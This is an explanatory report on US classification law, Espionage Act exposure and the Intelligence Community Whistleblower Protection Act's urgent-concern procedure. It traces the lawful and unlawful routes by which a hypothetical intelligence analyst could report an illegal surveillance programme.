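# Reporting classified wrongdoing without unauthorized disclosure of state secrets

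## State secrets, clearances and who may be told

People who work in secret US government programmes agree to keep what they learn there secret, and some of them come across illegal conduct. US law specifies whom they may tell and how the report must reach that person. By following these rules, they can inform someone with the power to stop the conduct without exposing the secret. If they don't, they can lose their job and clearance, and sometimes go to prison, even if they are right that the conduct is illegal. An AI agent that finds evidence of a crime while handling classified material faces a similar problem.

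Suppose an analyst at an intelligence agency learns through her work that a secret surveillance programme is collecting the communications of people whom the law protects from such collection. She could tell her supervisor or the agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog who investigates complaints and reports to the agency head and to Congress. She could also tell a member of the House or Senate select committee that oversees US intelligence agencies, a lawyer, or a reporter. Even if she discloses the same facts each time, some of these conversations are lawful and others may be crimes.

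### How information becomes classified

Classified information is information the government has formally marked as secret because its release could damage national security. The rules come mostly from the President, currently through the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). That order was still in force in August 2026, when the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives unit that supervises the classification system, named it as the governing order in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). Information about nuclear weapons is the main exception, because a statute, the Atomic Energy Act, governs it.

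Under the order, an official can classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have written authority to classify. The government must own, produce or control the information. The subject must appear on a fixed list, which includes military plans, foreign relations, and intelligence activities, sources and methods. The official must also judge that unauthorized disclosure "reasonably could be expected to result in damage to the national security", and must be able to identify or describe that damage. The expected damage sets the level: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. An official who has significant doubt about the need to classify should not do so, and one who has significant doubt about the level should choose the lower one.

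Most classified documents get their status through derivative classification, which requires anyone who summarizes or paraphrases classified material to carry its markings over to the new document. The last government-wide counts, for 2017, were 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published in September 2026. If the analyst writes a complaint in her own words that restates what she read in Top Secret files, the complaint is also Top Secret. Cutting it down to unclassified facts may not help, because the order also lets officials classify a compilation of such facts when together they reveal a connection that itself needs protection.

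### Clearance, need to know and compartments

The Obama administration's order sets three conditions for access. An agency must have found the person eligible, which is what people ordinarily mean by a clearance. The person must have signed a non-disclosure agreement. The person must also have a need to know, meaning that someone in the executive branch has determined that they require the information "to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized governmental function". So the analyst's friend at work may hold the same Top Secret clearance and still have no right to hear about the surveillance programme.

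People who get access to classified information sign a non-disclosure agreement, which makes secrecy a personal promise as well as a workplace rule. They also receive training on the criminal, civil and administrative penalties for breaking the agreement. It can require them to submit their writing for government review before publication, and they may not take classified information with them when they resign.

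A compartment is a subset of classified information open only to people specifically admitted to it, whatever their clearance. The order calls these arrangements "special access programs". Only a few senior officials may create one, and for intelligence sources, methods and activities that official is the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the US intelligence agencies as a group. Unless a statute requires the programme, the official creating it must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal access rules for its level would not protect it. The number of people admitted should be "reasonably small". For the most sensitive programmes, an agency head may deny access to all ISOO staff except the director.

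The analyst's programme would very likely be in a compartment, which limits whom she can tell more than the classification level does. A cleared recipient for her report must have the clearance, access to the compartment and a need to know for that particular report, so the same official can be a cleared recipient for one complaint but not for another.

### What makes a disclosure unauthorized

The order defines unauthorized disclosure as "a communication or physical transfer of classified information to an unauthorized recipient". A deliberate unauthorized disclosure is a leak, and an accidental one is a spill. Because the definition depends on who receives the information, an authorized briefing and a leak can have identical contents.

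How classified information is sent also matters. Nobody may remove it from official premises without authorization, and agencies must control how it is stored and transmitted. Under the order, any knowing, wilful or negligent act that could reasonably be expected to result in an unauthorized disclosure is also a violation, even if no disclosure follows. If the analyst emails the file from her home computer to an investigator admitted to the compartment, she still breaks the rules, because the message passes through systems that people without clearances run and can read.

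In an emergency, the order allows an agency head or designee to authorize disclosure to people who would otherwise be ineligible, if there is an imminent threat to life or the defence of the homeland requires it. It does not allow employees to invoke this exception themselves, however grave they believe the matter is.

### The analyst's five choices

Reporting to her supervisor raises the fewest secrecy problems. If he runs the programme, he already has access, so she can talk to him in a secure room without revealing the secret to anyone new. He may also be able to stop the collection that afternoon. But he may have approved it himself, which would give him more reason than any other official to bury her report.

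An inspector general works inside the agency but outside the programme's management. An employee who reports to one must still make sure that whoever takes the complaint is cleared to receive it. If the report's content and recipient meet certain legal conditions, it is a protected disclosure, and the law forbids reprisal against her. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024), a history written for the Congressional Research Service, lists three statutes that set out how intelligence employees can make a protected disclosure to an inspector general. *Making Lawful Disclosures*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, explains that the ban covers retaliation against both her job and her security clearance. The inspector general must also keep her name confidential unless she consents or disclosure becomes unavoidable during the investigation.

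Telling a member of an intelligence committee takes the secret outside the executive branch. The law allows this, but holding elected office does not by itself entitle a member of Congress to receive every secret. According to DeVine, a complaint that qualifies as an "urgent concern" normally starts with an inspector general, who passes it on if it is credible. If that fails, the analyst may go to the intelligence committees herself, but she must first give notice through the inspector general and follow the agency head's instructions on secure handling. This procedure does not allow her to tell her own representative unless he sits on one of those committees.

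A lawyer's duty of confidentiality does not replace a security clearance. The access conditions in the Obama administration's order on classified information contain no exception for legal counsel, so a private lawyer is an unauthorized recipient until the government clears that lawyer for the information in question. An analyst can ask an uncleared lawyer how to file a complaint, which deadlines apply and what protection she would have. Describing the classified programme to that lawyer would be an unauthorized disclosure, even if she did it to get advice on reporting lawfully.

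The reporter is the clearest example of someone the analyst is not authorized to tell. The reporter is not a cleared recipient, the whistleblower protections do not cover classified disclosures to the media, and the analyst may face prosecution. Publicity might end the surveillance faster than any official would, but it would not release her colleagues from secrecy, because leaked information does not automatically lose its classification.

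### The ban on classifying to hide illegality

Under section 1.7 of the order, nobody may classify information, or keep it classified, in order to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error", or to prevent embarrassment to a person or agency. An executive order of 2 April 1982 had the same rule in nearly the same words. The analyst might reason from this rule that if the programme is illegal, its classification is void and she is free to speak.

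The reasoning fails, first, because the ban in section 1.7 concerns the purpose of classification. An official who classifies a surveillance programme to protect a collection technique has a permitted reason, and the technique may deserve protection even if the agency is using it on the wrong people. To show a breach, the analyst would have to show why somebody classified the material, which is much harder than showing what the programme does.

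Even a clear breach would not by itself declassify the information. Under the order, only these officials can do that: the person who made the original classification decision, that person's successor, certain supervisors, and others with written authority. The analyst does not gain this authority by being right about the breach. She also could not ask a court to enforce section 1.7, because the order creates no right "enforceable at law" against the government.

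The clause on penalties for disclosure refers to information "properly classified" under the order, so an employee could argue that it does not cover information classified to hide a crime. This argument offers weak protection, because the next clauses penalize breaches of any other provision of the order, the definition of unauthorized disclosure does not contain the word "properly", and she would be arguing before officials who had already decided to punish her. On paper, the same section also penalizes officials who classify information in violation of the order, with the same range of sanctions, from reprimand to removal.

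### Challenging a classification

The order lets authorized holders of information formally challenge a classification they believe in good faith is improper. They are "encouraged and expected" to do so, and agencies must ensure that nobody retaliates against them. The holder writes to an official with classification authority over the information, and ISOO's *Classification Challenges* stresses that the letter need only question why the information is classified, or why it is classified at that level. Informal questions are also welcome.

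According to the National Archives' *Classification Challenges*, an agency has 60 days to answer a challenge, or to acknowledge it and give a date for its answer. If the agency refuses the challenge, the challenger can appeal within the agency, which has 90 days to respond. The challenger can go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel after that response, or if the agency has not answered the challenge within 120 days or the appeal within 90. The panel has members from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor's staff, and can overrule the agency by majority vote. The agency then has 60 days to petition the President. The information stays classified until the decision is final.

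An agency that refuses a challenge on the last permitted day and then takes the full 90 days to decide the appeal will have used seven months before the panel opens the file. ISOO announced in August 2026 that the panel had more than 1,200 appeals on its docket, over half of them because an agency had missed a deadline. That figure is mostly indirect evidence about challenges, because it also includes requests from the public to declassify documents. The announcement also introduced new procedures, including a vote on whether to send the undecided cases back to the agencies.

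For the analyst, delay is the smaller problem. A classification challenge is a way to dispute whether information is properly classified, not whether the surveillance is legal, and the official who receives the challenge may be the one who classified the programme. Even if she won and the agency declassified every page, the collection could continue.

### What secrecy protects and what it hides

The case for secrecy applies even to a programme that breaks the law. Even if half the collection was illegal, an analyst who published how the surveillance works could help its legitimate targets avoid it and might expose an informant or a foreign partner.

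A secret surveillance programme is hidden from some of the people who could stop it. Its victims cannot sue over surveillance they have never heard of, and legislators cannot question officials about it. Need-to-know rules keep out foreign spies, but they also exclude colleagues in other offices who would have objected. Lauren Harper, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that overclassification deprives lawmakers and the public of insight into whether government conduct is lawful.

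Officials inside the system concede much of the complaint about overclassification. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) reports that inspectors found deficiencies in eight of the nine guides they examined, which agencies use to decide what to classify. A Pentagon memo of 5 October 2026, quoted in ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, attributes "incorrect classifications" to outdated procedures. This is good evidence of carelessness but much weaker evidence of concealment, because the guides had faults such as a missing signature, an unstated level or no specific reason for classifying, and neither document measures how often officials classify something to hide a crime.

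Accountability can help protect secrets. DeVine tentatively argues that employees who trust the official channels are more likely to use them and so keep classified information secure, while those who distrust them are more likely to stay silent or take their complaints elsewhere. If he is right, an agency that ignores an employee's complaint makes a leak more likely.

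## The criminal law on disclosing secrets

US law has no general crime of disclosing classified information. Prosecutors rely on narrower statutes, each with its own elements (the facts they must prove beyond reasonable doubt). Three matter most to the analyst who has found an illegal surveillance programme. Section 793 of Title 18, part of the Espionage Act of 1917, covers information about national defence, Section 798 covers communications intelligence, and a third statute protects the identities of covert agents. None has an exception for information that reveals a crime.

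### Section 793, element by element

Section 793 of the U.S. Code, *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, applies to spies but also to people who never meant to help a foreign power. Under subsection (d), someone who lawfully holds national defence information commits a crime if they wilfully pass it to a person "not entitled to receive it", or wilfully keep it after an entitled officer demands it back. Subsection (e) covers someone whose possession is unauthorized. It bans the same transfers, but it also makes wilfully keeping the material a crime even if no one has asked for it back.

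Prosecutors used both subsections against John Bolton, President Trump's former national security adviser. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Bolton*, the indictment had eight counts of transmission under (d) and ten of retention under (e). A charge brought under the wrong subsection can be dismissed. IANS (2026) reported that a federal judge in Virginia dismissed a retention charge against the foreign-policy scholar Ashley Tellis in April 2026, after his lawyers argued that prosecutors had used the wrong provision. Tellis held a high-level clearance and the government had entrusted the documents to him, so his lawyers argued that his possession was authorized. The order was brief and left prosecutors free to charge him again. The ruling would not help an analyst who gave a file to a reporter, because both subsections prohibit that.

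**National defence information.** Congress wrote the original statute decades before presidents created the modern classification system, and prosecutors need not prove that the information was marked classified. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court read "national defense" broadly, to include the armed forces and related preparations. Lower courts have added limits. In the leading case, *United States v. Morison* (1988), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a naval intelligence analyst who sent satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier to a British defence magazine. The trial judge had told the jury that the government must have held the information closely, and that its release must be potentially damaging to the United States or useful to an enemy.

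Courts disagree about the second limit. Stephen Kim, a State Department contractor, was charged over what he told a Fox News reporter about North Korea. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the judge ruled in 2011 that Kim could argue at trial that the information was already public or improperly classified. In 2013 the same judge declined to make prosecutors prove potential damage. Under the 2011 ruling, the analyst could tell a jury that her agency should never have classified the surveillance programme. She would still have to persuade them that the programme did not relate to national defence, and its illegality does little to show that.

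The person must have **"reason to believe"** that someone could use the information to harm the United States or to help a foreign country. Either is enough, so the text covers a disclosure that helps an ally and harms nobody. Courts have required this for information in a person's head but not for documents, which makes it easier to convict someone who hands over a file than someone who describes it from memory.

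In *United States v. Rosen* (2006), a case about two former employees of a pro-Israel lobbying group, Judge T.S. Ellis read the phrase more favorably to defendants, requiring prosecutors to show a bad-faith purpose when the disclosure was oral. In the 2012 prosecution of former CIA officer John Kiriakou, another judge in the same Virginia district refused to follow Ellis, partly because Kiriakou was a government insider whose training had taught him the danger of disclosure. The analyst has had the same kind of training, so she should expect the less favorable reading.

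The judge in *Morison* told the jury that an act is wilful if it is done with the specific intent to do something the law forbids. Prosecutors must show that the analyst knew she was breaking the law, but not that she wanted to hurt the country. This protects honest mistakes, because an analyst who reasonably believed that an investigator had been admitted to the compartment did not wilfully tell an unauthorized person.

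The wilfulness requirement is also one reason courts keep rejecting the complaint that the statute is too vague. The Knight Institute's *District Ct. Op., United States v. Rosen et al* (2006) notes that Ellis relied partly on that requirement. The court in the Knight Institute's *District Ct. Op., United States v. Drake* (2011), which concerned the prosecution of a National Security Agency official, found subsection (e) neither vague nor overbroad. When Donald Trump's lawyers challenged the provision in his documents case, the judge thought striking it down would be "quite an extraordinary" step and declined to do so, Fortune (2024) reported.

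Section 793 does not define the phrase "not entitled to receive it". The appeals court in *Morison* relied on the executive branch's own classification rules to interpret it. On that reading, a recipient is entitled only if the executive has granted a clearance and found a need to know. This works well enough for colleagues and reporters but is problematic when the recipient is a member of Congress.

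Subsection (f) punishes a person entrusted with defence information who, through gross negligence, lets someone remove it from its proper place or lets it reach an unauthorised person. It also punishes a person who knows that material has gone astray and fails to report this promptly to a superior. Neither offence requires wilfulness. An analyst who drafts her complaint on a home laptop risks liability under the gross-negligence clause even if she intends to send it to a cleared investigator. In principle, so might an official who lets a badly supervised AI agent send a file out. Prosecutors have rarely used this clause, so it is hard to say how far it reaches.

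### Communications intelligence and covert agents

Section 798 fits the analyst's facts better than section 793. It prohibits "knowingly and willfully" giving an unauthorized person classified information about US communications intelligence, the interception of other people's communications. It also covers codes, the equipment used for interception, and material obtained by intercepting a foreign government's messages. The section bans publication as well as private disclosure.

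Under section 798, prosecutors must prove that the information was classified, but not that the defendant had reason to believe anyone would suffer harm. The section defines classified information as information an agency has designated for limited distribution "for reasons of national security". In *United States v. Boyce* (1979), a federal appeals court held that the fact of classification is enough and that its propriety is irrelevant. The ruling leaves the analyst little room to argue that an agency that classifies a document to hide a crime is not acting for reasons of national security. Her objection that the document was improperly classified would therefore carry less weight here than under section 793.

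The covert-agent statute, 50 U.S.C. 3121, protects undercover intelligence officers and secret informants. A person with authorized access to classified information breaks it by intentionally identifying such an agent to someone not authorized to receive classified information, while knowing that the government is actively concealing its relationship with the agent. The law could apply to the analyst if her complaint named an informant whose reports had led to the surveillance, but she can usually leave the name out.

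| Offence | Maximum prison term per count | Express exemption for Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Section 793(d) and (e): wilfully passing on or keeping defence information | 10 years | None |
| Section 793(f): losing it through gross negligence, or failing to report its loss | 10 years | None |
| Section 798: disclosing communications intelligence | 10 years | Regular committees, "upon lawful demand" |
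| Section 3121: identifying a covert agent, after access to information that identifies the agent | 15 years | The intelligence committees |
| Section 3121: identifying a covert agent learned of through access to other classified information | 10 years | The intelligence committees |
| Section 3121: a pattern of activities meant to expose covert agents | 3 years | The intelligence committees |

Each offence can also carry a fine. Delivering defence information to a foreign government is a separate crime under section 794, punishable by up to life imprisonment or, in some cases, death.

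The two exemptions for Congress differ in whether a committee must first demand the information. Section 798(c) covers information that a committee has lawfully demanded, so an analyst who answers a committee's request is safe under that section, while one who volunteers information has a weaker claim to the exemption. It also names only committees, not individual members. The covert-agent exemption, which DeVine mentions in his history of the whistleblower laws, covers information sent directly to either intelligence committee, even if the committee did not demand it.

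### Is Congress "entitled" to receive secrets?

Section 793 has no exemption of either kind. If the analyst takes her evidence to an intelligence committee without permission, the case against her depends on whether the committee is "entitled to receive it". Lawyers can argue that Congress left out an exemption deliberately, since it had written two elsewhere, or that it saw no need for one because it regarded its own committees as already entitled.

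The executive branch says the President decides who may have access to national security information. Its main authority is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), about a labourer at a submarine base who lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance. The Supreme Court held that a civil-service appeals board could not review the reasons for the denial. In explaining why, it said the President's power to control access to such information comes primarily from the Constitution and does not depend on a grant from Congress.

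In November 1996, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch its legal opinions, concluded that no statute could give lower-ranking officials a right to share classified information with a member of Congress without official authorization. The House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998* (1998) quotes the office's claim that the President has "ultimate and unimpeded authority" over such information, with no exception for disclosures to Congress.

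The opinion arose from a disclosure by Richard Nuccio, a State Department official who had told a member of the House Intelligence Committee about a CIA informant's links to killings in Guatemala. He lost his access to classified information, but prosecutors did not charge him.

The Senate responded with a provision directing the President to inform employees that they could lawfully take classified evidence of wrongdoing to the appropriate oversight committee or to their own representatives. The administration threatened a veto. In March 1998 the Senate passed a modified version 93 to 1, and the administration threatened a veto again.

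The House Intelligence Committee then heard both sides of the constitutional argument. Randolph Moss of the Justice Department testified that only someone acting on the President's authority could decide to disclose classified information, and that Congress could not let subordinates bypass review. Louis Fisher, a specialist at the Congressional Research Service, replied that the framers had made national security a shared responsibility. He argued that making the President commander in chief put the military under civilian control and did not deny legislators the information they need to supervise the executive.

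Officials also gave practical reasons for keeping some control. The CIA's general counsel described a covert action that the President had revealed only to a few congressional leaders, and said a whistleblower might expose it to other members or to uncleared staff. He also worried that a careless remark about an espionage investigation could alert the suspect. The committee found these examples compelling but still rejected the constitutional theory. It removed from its bill a clause that would have acknowledged an agency head's power to block a disclosure in exceptional cases.

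The resulting statute contains a finding that Congress has a "need to know" when someone alleges misconduct in the executive branch, and that this extends to the intelligence agencies. The executive branch uses the same term for one of its conditions for access to classified information. The committee's version of the bill also stated that "no basis in law exists" for requiring prior authorization of such disclosures to the intelligence committees. President Clinton signed the act in October 1998 with a statement that it did not constrain his constitutional authority to review and, where appropriate, control disclosures of classified information to Congress.

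*Egan* supports the executive's position less than the executive claims. The case concerned a personnel board's power to second-guess a clearance decision, not a congressional request for information. The Court also qualified its remarks about deference with the words "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". But a congressional finding carries less legal weight than a rule, and in 1998 Congress did not amend section 793 to say that its intelligence committees are entitled to evidence of illegality. A court following *Morison* would probably start with the executive's access rules, which favour the government.

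An analyst who went to the committee anyway might have a better argument about her state of mind. She could argue that she did not act wilfully because she relied on a finding in an act of Congress and honestly believed the committee was entitled to her evidence. The nondisclosure agreement that CIA employees signed at the time stated that it did not prohibit reporting unlawful activity directly to the intelligence committees, if the employee followed the rules for secure handling. No court appears to have decided whether this defence would work. The committee reported in 1998 that it knew of no intelligence managers who, before the dispute, had punished employees for approaching it directly. That suggests a low risk of prosecution, although such tolerance was informal and could end without notice.

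### Good motives and the missing defence

A public-interest defence lets a defendant admit the disclosure and be acquitted on the ground that the public needed to know. Canada's secrecy law has one, with conditions. US statutes do not mention such a defence, and US courts have declined to create it.

In *Morison* the defendant argued that Congress meant section 793 to apply to spies, not to people who talk to the press. The appeals court held that the text covers both and that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press, did not shield him. In a separate opinion, Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson accepted that leaks can inform the public, but thought that reversing the conviction on that ground would let every government worker with access to secrets decide alone which to release. This is still the best argument against such a defence. The analyst knows what is wrong with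 her surveillance programme but may not know what else she would expose by describing it.

Later rulings have given motive even less weight. Ellis's ruling in *Rosen* was more helpful to defendants than most, but he wrote that a person who knowingly breaks the law by giving classified documents to the media can be guilty even if he regards it as an act of patriotism. The judge in Kiriakou's case treated a good motive as irrelevant to guilt. The analyst could prove that the programme was illegal, that her supervisors ignored her and that publication stopped it, and still have no defence.

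Motive can affect the sentence. John Bolton was not a whistleblower, but his case shows how far punishment can fall below the maximum. AP's *Ex-Trump adviser John Bolton to be sentenced for sending classified material* (2026) reports that he sent his wife and daughter hundreds of pages of diary-style notes. His lawyers said he wanted to preserve a record for historians, and prosecutors said he wanted material for a book. A hacker linked to Iran later broke into his email account. Bolton pleaded guilty to one count of retention, and prosecutors asked for five years. ABC News' *Ex-Trump adviser John Bolton sentenced to 6 months over classified docs* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the judge gave him six months and counted his long experience with secrets against him. A judge would probably hold an intelligence analyst's training against her in the same way.

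Supporters of a defence reply that the present law treats all leakers alike. *The Public Interest Defense*, an article in a Northwestern University law journal, concedes that the public interest is subjective but points out that national security is too. It argues that people who risk prosecution to inform the public should at least have a chance to be heard. The Intercept (2022) complained that the Espionage Act lets prosecutors win quick convictions without a trial. Guilty pleas also give appeals courts few chances to reconsider *Morison*.

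In March 2026 Rashida Tlaib, a Democratic representative from Michigan, introduced the *Daniel Ellsberg Press Freedom and Whistleblower Protection Act of 2026*, named after the man who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *Tlaib Introduces Bill to Protect Whistleblowers and Journalists* (2026), published by her office, lists six cosponsors and the support of the American Civil Liberties Union. The bill went to the House Judiciary Committee. In June she offered similar text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026).

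The amendment would make prosecutors prove a specific intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. It would guarantee defendants the right to testify about their purpose, and it would create a defence for anyone who acted to disclose a violation of law, gross mismanagement or abuse of authority to the public. The intent requirement would matter most for the analyst, because it would defeat most charges over a disclosure to Congress, a lawyer or the press. The new defence would cover only people who meant to inform the public, so someone who wanted only to warn her own representative might not qualify. The amendment would not change the covert-agent statute.

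Earlier attempts give little reason for optimism. The Dissenter's *US Congresswoman Tlaib Reintroduces Amendment To Reform Espionage Act* reports that the House Rules Committee blocked one version as out of order. A similar 2020 proposal by Tulsi Gabbard, then a Hawaii representative and later Director of National Intelligence, also failed.

### The analyst's exposure

The analyst's criminal risk is negligible if she tells a supervisor who runs the surveillance programme, because he is entitled to the information under section 793 and authorized to receive it under section 798. The risk rises if she instead tells a more senior manager outside the compartment, but prosecutors would still have to show that she knew the manager lacked access.

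The analyst also faces negligible criminal risk if she submits a complaint, through a system approved for Top Secret material, to an inspector general's investigator who is cleared for the compartment. She is most likely to make a mistake through carelessness, such as leaving a classified complaint on an ordinary telephone hotline or typing it into a public web form, where it could reach people who are not entitled to it. If she knew it would reach them, she could not call the disclosure an accident.

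If she goes to an intelligence committee, her legal risk depends on how she delivers the complaint. If her agency forwards it, or she follows the agency's instructions on secure handling, the executive has approved the transfer and the risk is again negligible. If she brings the same evidence unannounced, her position under section 793 is uncertain, for the reasons that divided the branches in 1998. Her position under section 798 is also uncertain, because nobody has demanded the information. She might reduce the section 798 risk by sending the committee only an unclassified message that she has something to report, and waiting for it to ask. Going to her own representative is a worse choice if he does not sit on an intelligence committee, because neither exemption covers disclosure to an individual member outside the committees.

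The analyst clearly risks prosecution if she describes the programme to an uncleared lawyer. She knows the lawyer is not entitled to the information, and her motive of seeking legal advice is not a defence. Prosecutors might decide not to charge a confidential conversation that went no further, but she would be relying on their restraint. The lawyer could be at risk too, as officials warned one complainant's counsel in 2026. Aftergood (2006), in *Recipients of “Leaks” May Be Prosecuted, Court Rules*, called Ellis's decision a "momentous expansion" of government authority because it allowed the prosecution of private citizens without clearances who receive secrets and pass them on.

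Disclosure to a reporter is the clearest case. *Morison* covers it under section 793, and section 798 also applies if the story is about interception. In May 2026 a federal judge refused to let the Justice Department examine devices that the FBI had seized from a Washington Post reporter during a leak investigation, according to Media Confidential's *Second Judge Blocks DOJ From Examining WaPo Reporter's Devices* (2026). Such a ruling may make a source harder to identify, but it gives no defence to a source whom prosecutors have already identified.

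## The urgent-concern route to the intelligence committees

The analyst can use the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 to get her evidence to an intelligence committee without the legal uncertainty of approaching it unannounced. Under the act, an inspector general sends her complaint to the head of her agency, who must forward it to both intelligence committees. This can take as little as three weeks if every official meets the deadlines.

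Despite its name, the act originally set out only a procedure. DeVine recounts that specific protection against reprisal came later. The House Intelligence Committee called the procedure a "new and additional means" of reporting. Employees could already report through the CIA director or the agency's congressional affairs office, but the committee thought those routes left them too exposed.

Congress wrote the procedure into two statutes in 1998, one for the CIA's inspector general and one for the inspectors general of other departments. It added a third in 2010, when it created an inspector general for the whole intelligence community. The three texts are nearly identical, but the differences can affect where an employee should file.

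### Who may file, and with whom

Title 5 of the U.S. Code, which contains the statute for the departments, covers employees of the intelligence agencies and of their contractors. In December 2024 Congress extended coverage to former employees and contractors, if the complaint concerns their time in the job. According to DeVine, the 1998 act has no provision for members of the armed forces assigned to an intelligence agency, who rely on a separate military whistleblower law.

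Anyone who files an urgent concern must intend to report to Congress. Someone who only wants an inspector general to investigate can make an ordinary complaint, but that complaint does not start the deadlines for sending anything to the committees.

If the analyst works at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, she can file with the inspector general of the NSA, the Defense Department or the intelligence community. If she files with the NSA's inspector general, that office has seven days to pass the complaint to the Defense Department's inspector general. An FBI employee can file with the inspector general of the Justice Department or the intelligence community, and a CIA employee can file with the inspector general of the CIA or the intelligence community.

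In December 2024, Congress also changed how people file complaints under this procedure, through the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025*. Complaints must now be in writing. An inspector general must give reasonable help with writing them and, if writing is not feasible, must make a written record of what the employee says. This could help an analyst who cannot draft a Top Secret complaint on an approved computer without her managers noticing.

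Another change from the same year protects people who come across secrets they had no clearance to see. If they disclose the secrets to an intelligence inspector general and follow the security rules, the law treats the disclosure as authorized, so it does not violate their non-disclosure agreement, section 798 or any other law on unauthorized disclosure. This protection does not let anyone take documents home or store them there.

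### Three kinds of urgent concern

The broadest kind of urgent concern is a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or executive order, or deficiency in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity. Under the current definition, the activity must belong to the federal government and involve national security. A difference of opinion about public policy does not count. The analyst's complaint fits because she alleges that the surveillance breaks the law. Her case would be much weaker if she thought the programme was lawful but a waste of effort.

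An urgent concern can also be a false statement to Congress, or a wilful withholding of information from it, about a material fact relating to an intelligence activity. If an official had assured the committees that the programme collected nothing from protected people, the analyst could complain about the assurance as well as the collection.

The last kind of urgent concern is reprisal, or a threat of reprisal, against an employee for reporting an urgent concern. The House Intelligence Committee explained in 1998 that including it would give the CIA director a nondelegable duty to send reports of reprisal to Congress. An analyst whose supervisor threatened to demote her for filing a complaint could therefore file a second complaint about the threat.

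### The unclassified form

The inspector general of the intelligence community offers an unclassified form for these complaints, the *IC Whistleblower Protection Act Disclosure Form* (2024). It opens with a box in which the filer affirms that the submission and its attachments contain no classified information. Anyone whose submission may contain classified information must call the office's hotline, which has an open and a secure line, for submission instructions.

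The affirmation makes the filer responsible for a difficult judgement, because the form asks for as much detail as possible about dates, places and the people involved, and those are the details most likely to be classified. By signing, the filer also acknowledges that the office will review the form for classified content. The office does this after she has sent the form, so the review can only detect a spill that has already happened.

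For the broadest kind of urgent concern, the form has a further instruction to stop and contact the hotline about submitting classified information, so the analyst would not get past the first page. The form is more useful to someone reporting an unclassified false statement to Congress or an act of reprisal.

The form also includes a question about whether the filer intends to report to Congress, and she must choose whether the office may reveal her identity to others who need to know it. If she chooses confidentiality, the office may still disclose her identity in some cases, including to a Justice Department official who is deciding whether to prosecute. This edition dates from January 2024, so it still directs former employees elsewhere.

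### Fourteen days, then seven

The inspector general has 14 calendar days to decide whether the complaint appears credible, and must then send the complaint and the decision to the agency head. The agency head has seven calendar days to forward both to the intelligence committees, and may add comments. The inspector general must tell the employee about each step within three days.

Suppose the analyst files with the Defense Department's inspector general on 1 March and confirms the same day that she intends to report to Congress. The credibility decision is due by 15 March, and the complaint should reach the committees by 22 March. It should reach them by 29 March if she starts with the NSA's inspector general, who takes all seven days to pass it on, and confirms her intent to the Defense Department's inspector general only then.

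Her confirmation matters because of another change in December 2024. The 14 days now run from the day the employee confirms to the inspector general that she intends to report the complaint to Congress, rather than from the day the inspector general received it. An employee who files and waits, without confirming, may not have started the 14-day period. In April 2026, *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA*, a web page of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, still counted the 14 days from receipt. The analyst should confirm her intent in writing when she files, and keep a record of the date.

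The credibility decision is meant to be only a light check. The House Intelligence Committee wanted inspectors general to have a "limited ability" to judge the allegations as the employee reported them. The committee's bill would have given them 60 days, but the law gave them 14.

It is less clear whether Congress receives a complaint that fails the check. The 1998 act told the inspector general to send the agency head only complaints that appeared credible. Congress replaced that wording in 2001, according to the amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Inspector General for Agency*, an online copy of the CIA statute. The inspector general must now send notice of the decision "together with the complaint or information", and the agency head must forward what arrives. On a literal reading, Congress should receive even a complaint that the inspector general finds not credible. DeVine describes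 the duty as applying only to credible complaints, so an employee cannot count on the literal reading.

### When the complaint is about the agency head

An agency head who receives a complaint about his own conduct can declare a conflict of interest and return it. The inspector general then sends it to the Director of National Intelligence and, if the agency belongs to the Defense Department, to the Secretary of Defense. Each of them must then forward it within seven days.

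This arrangement depends on the agency head's honesty, because only he can declare that he has a conflict. If he says he has none, he keeps the complaint for up to seven days and can attach his comments before Congress sees it.

The inspector general of the intelligence community sends a complaint to the Director of National Intelligence even if it accuses the Director, according to the statute's text in PolicyRisk's *War and National Defense*, an online copy of Title 50. One complaint accusing the Director took eight months to reach Congress.

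The same statute offers a partial way around the Director. If an investigation by the inspector general focuses on a senior intelligence official, including the Director, the inspector general must immediately notify the intelligence committees and send them a report. But this duty arises only if there is an investigation, and the report need not include the employee's complaint. An NSA employee with evidence against the Director might do better to file with the Defense Department's inspector general, who sends complaints to a different official.

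### Going to the committees directly

If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or does not send it to the agency head accurately, the employee may contact either or both intelligence committees directly. She must first give the agency head a statement of her complaint and notice that she intends to contact the committees, and get the agency head's instructions on how to do so securely. Both steps go through the inspector general, and she must follow the instructions.

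Security direction consists of instructions on how to contact the committees securely. For the analyst, it might specify a secure room, an approved courier and the committee staff already admitted to the compartment. This is useful because she may have no other way to know which staff members are cleared to receive her report.

The law gives the agency head no power to refuse. The direction covers only how the employee contacts the committees, which is consistent with the House Intelligence Committee's rejection of any need for prior authorization. The committee also intended to let the employee give notice and obtain the direction anonymously, through the inspector general.

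But the statutes set no deadline for the direction and do not provide for an agency head who never sends it. He can block the direct route by not answering, without claiming any right to refuse. The analyst would then have to keep waiting or go to the committees without direction. If she goes without it, she loses the protection that depends on following the procedure and faces the uncertainty under section 793 that the procedure was supposed to remove.

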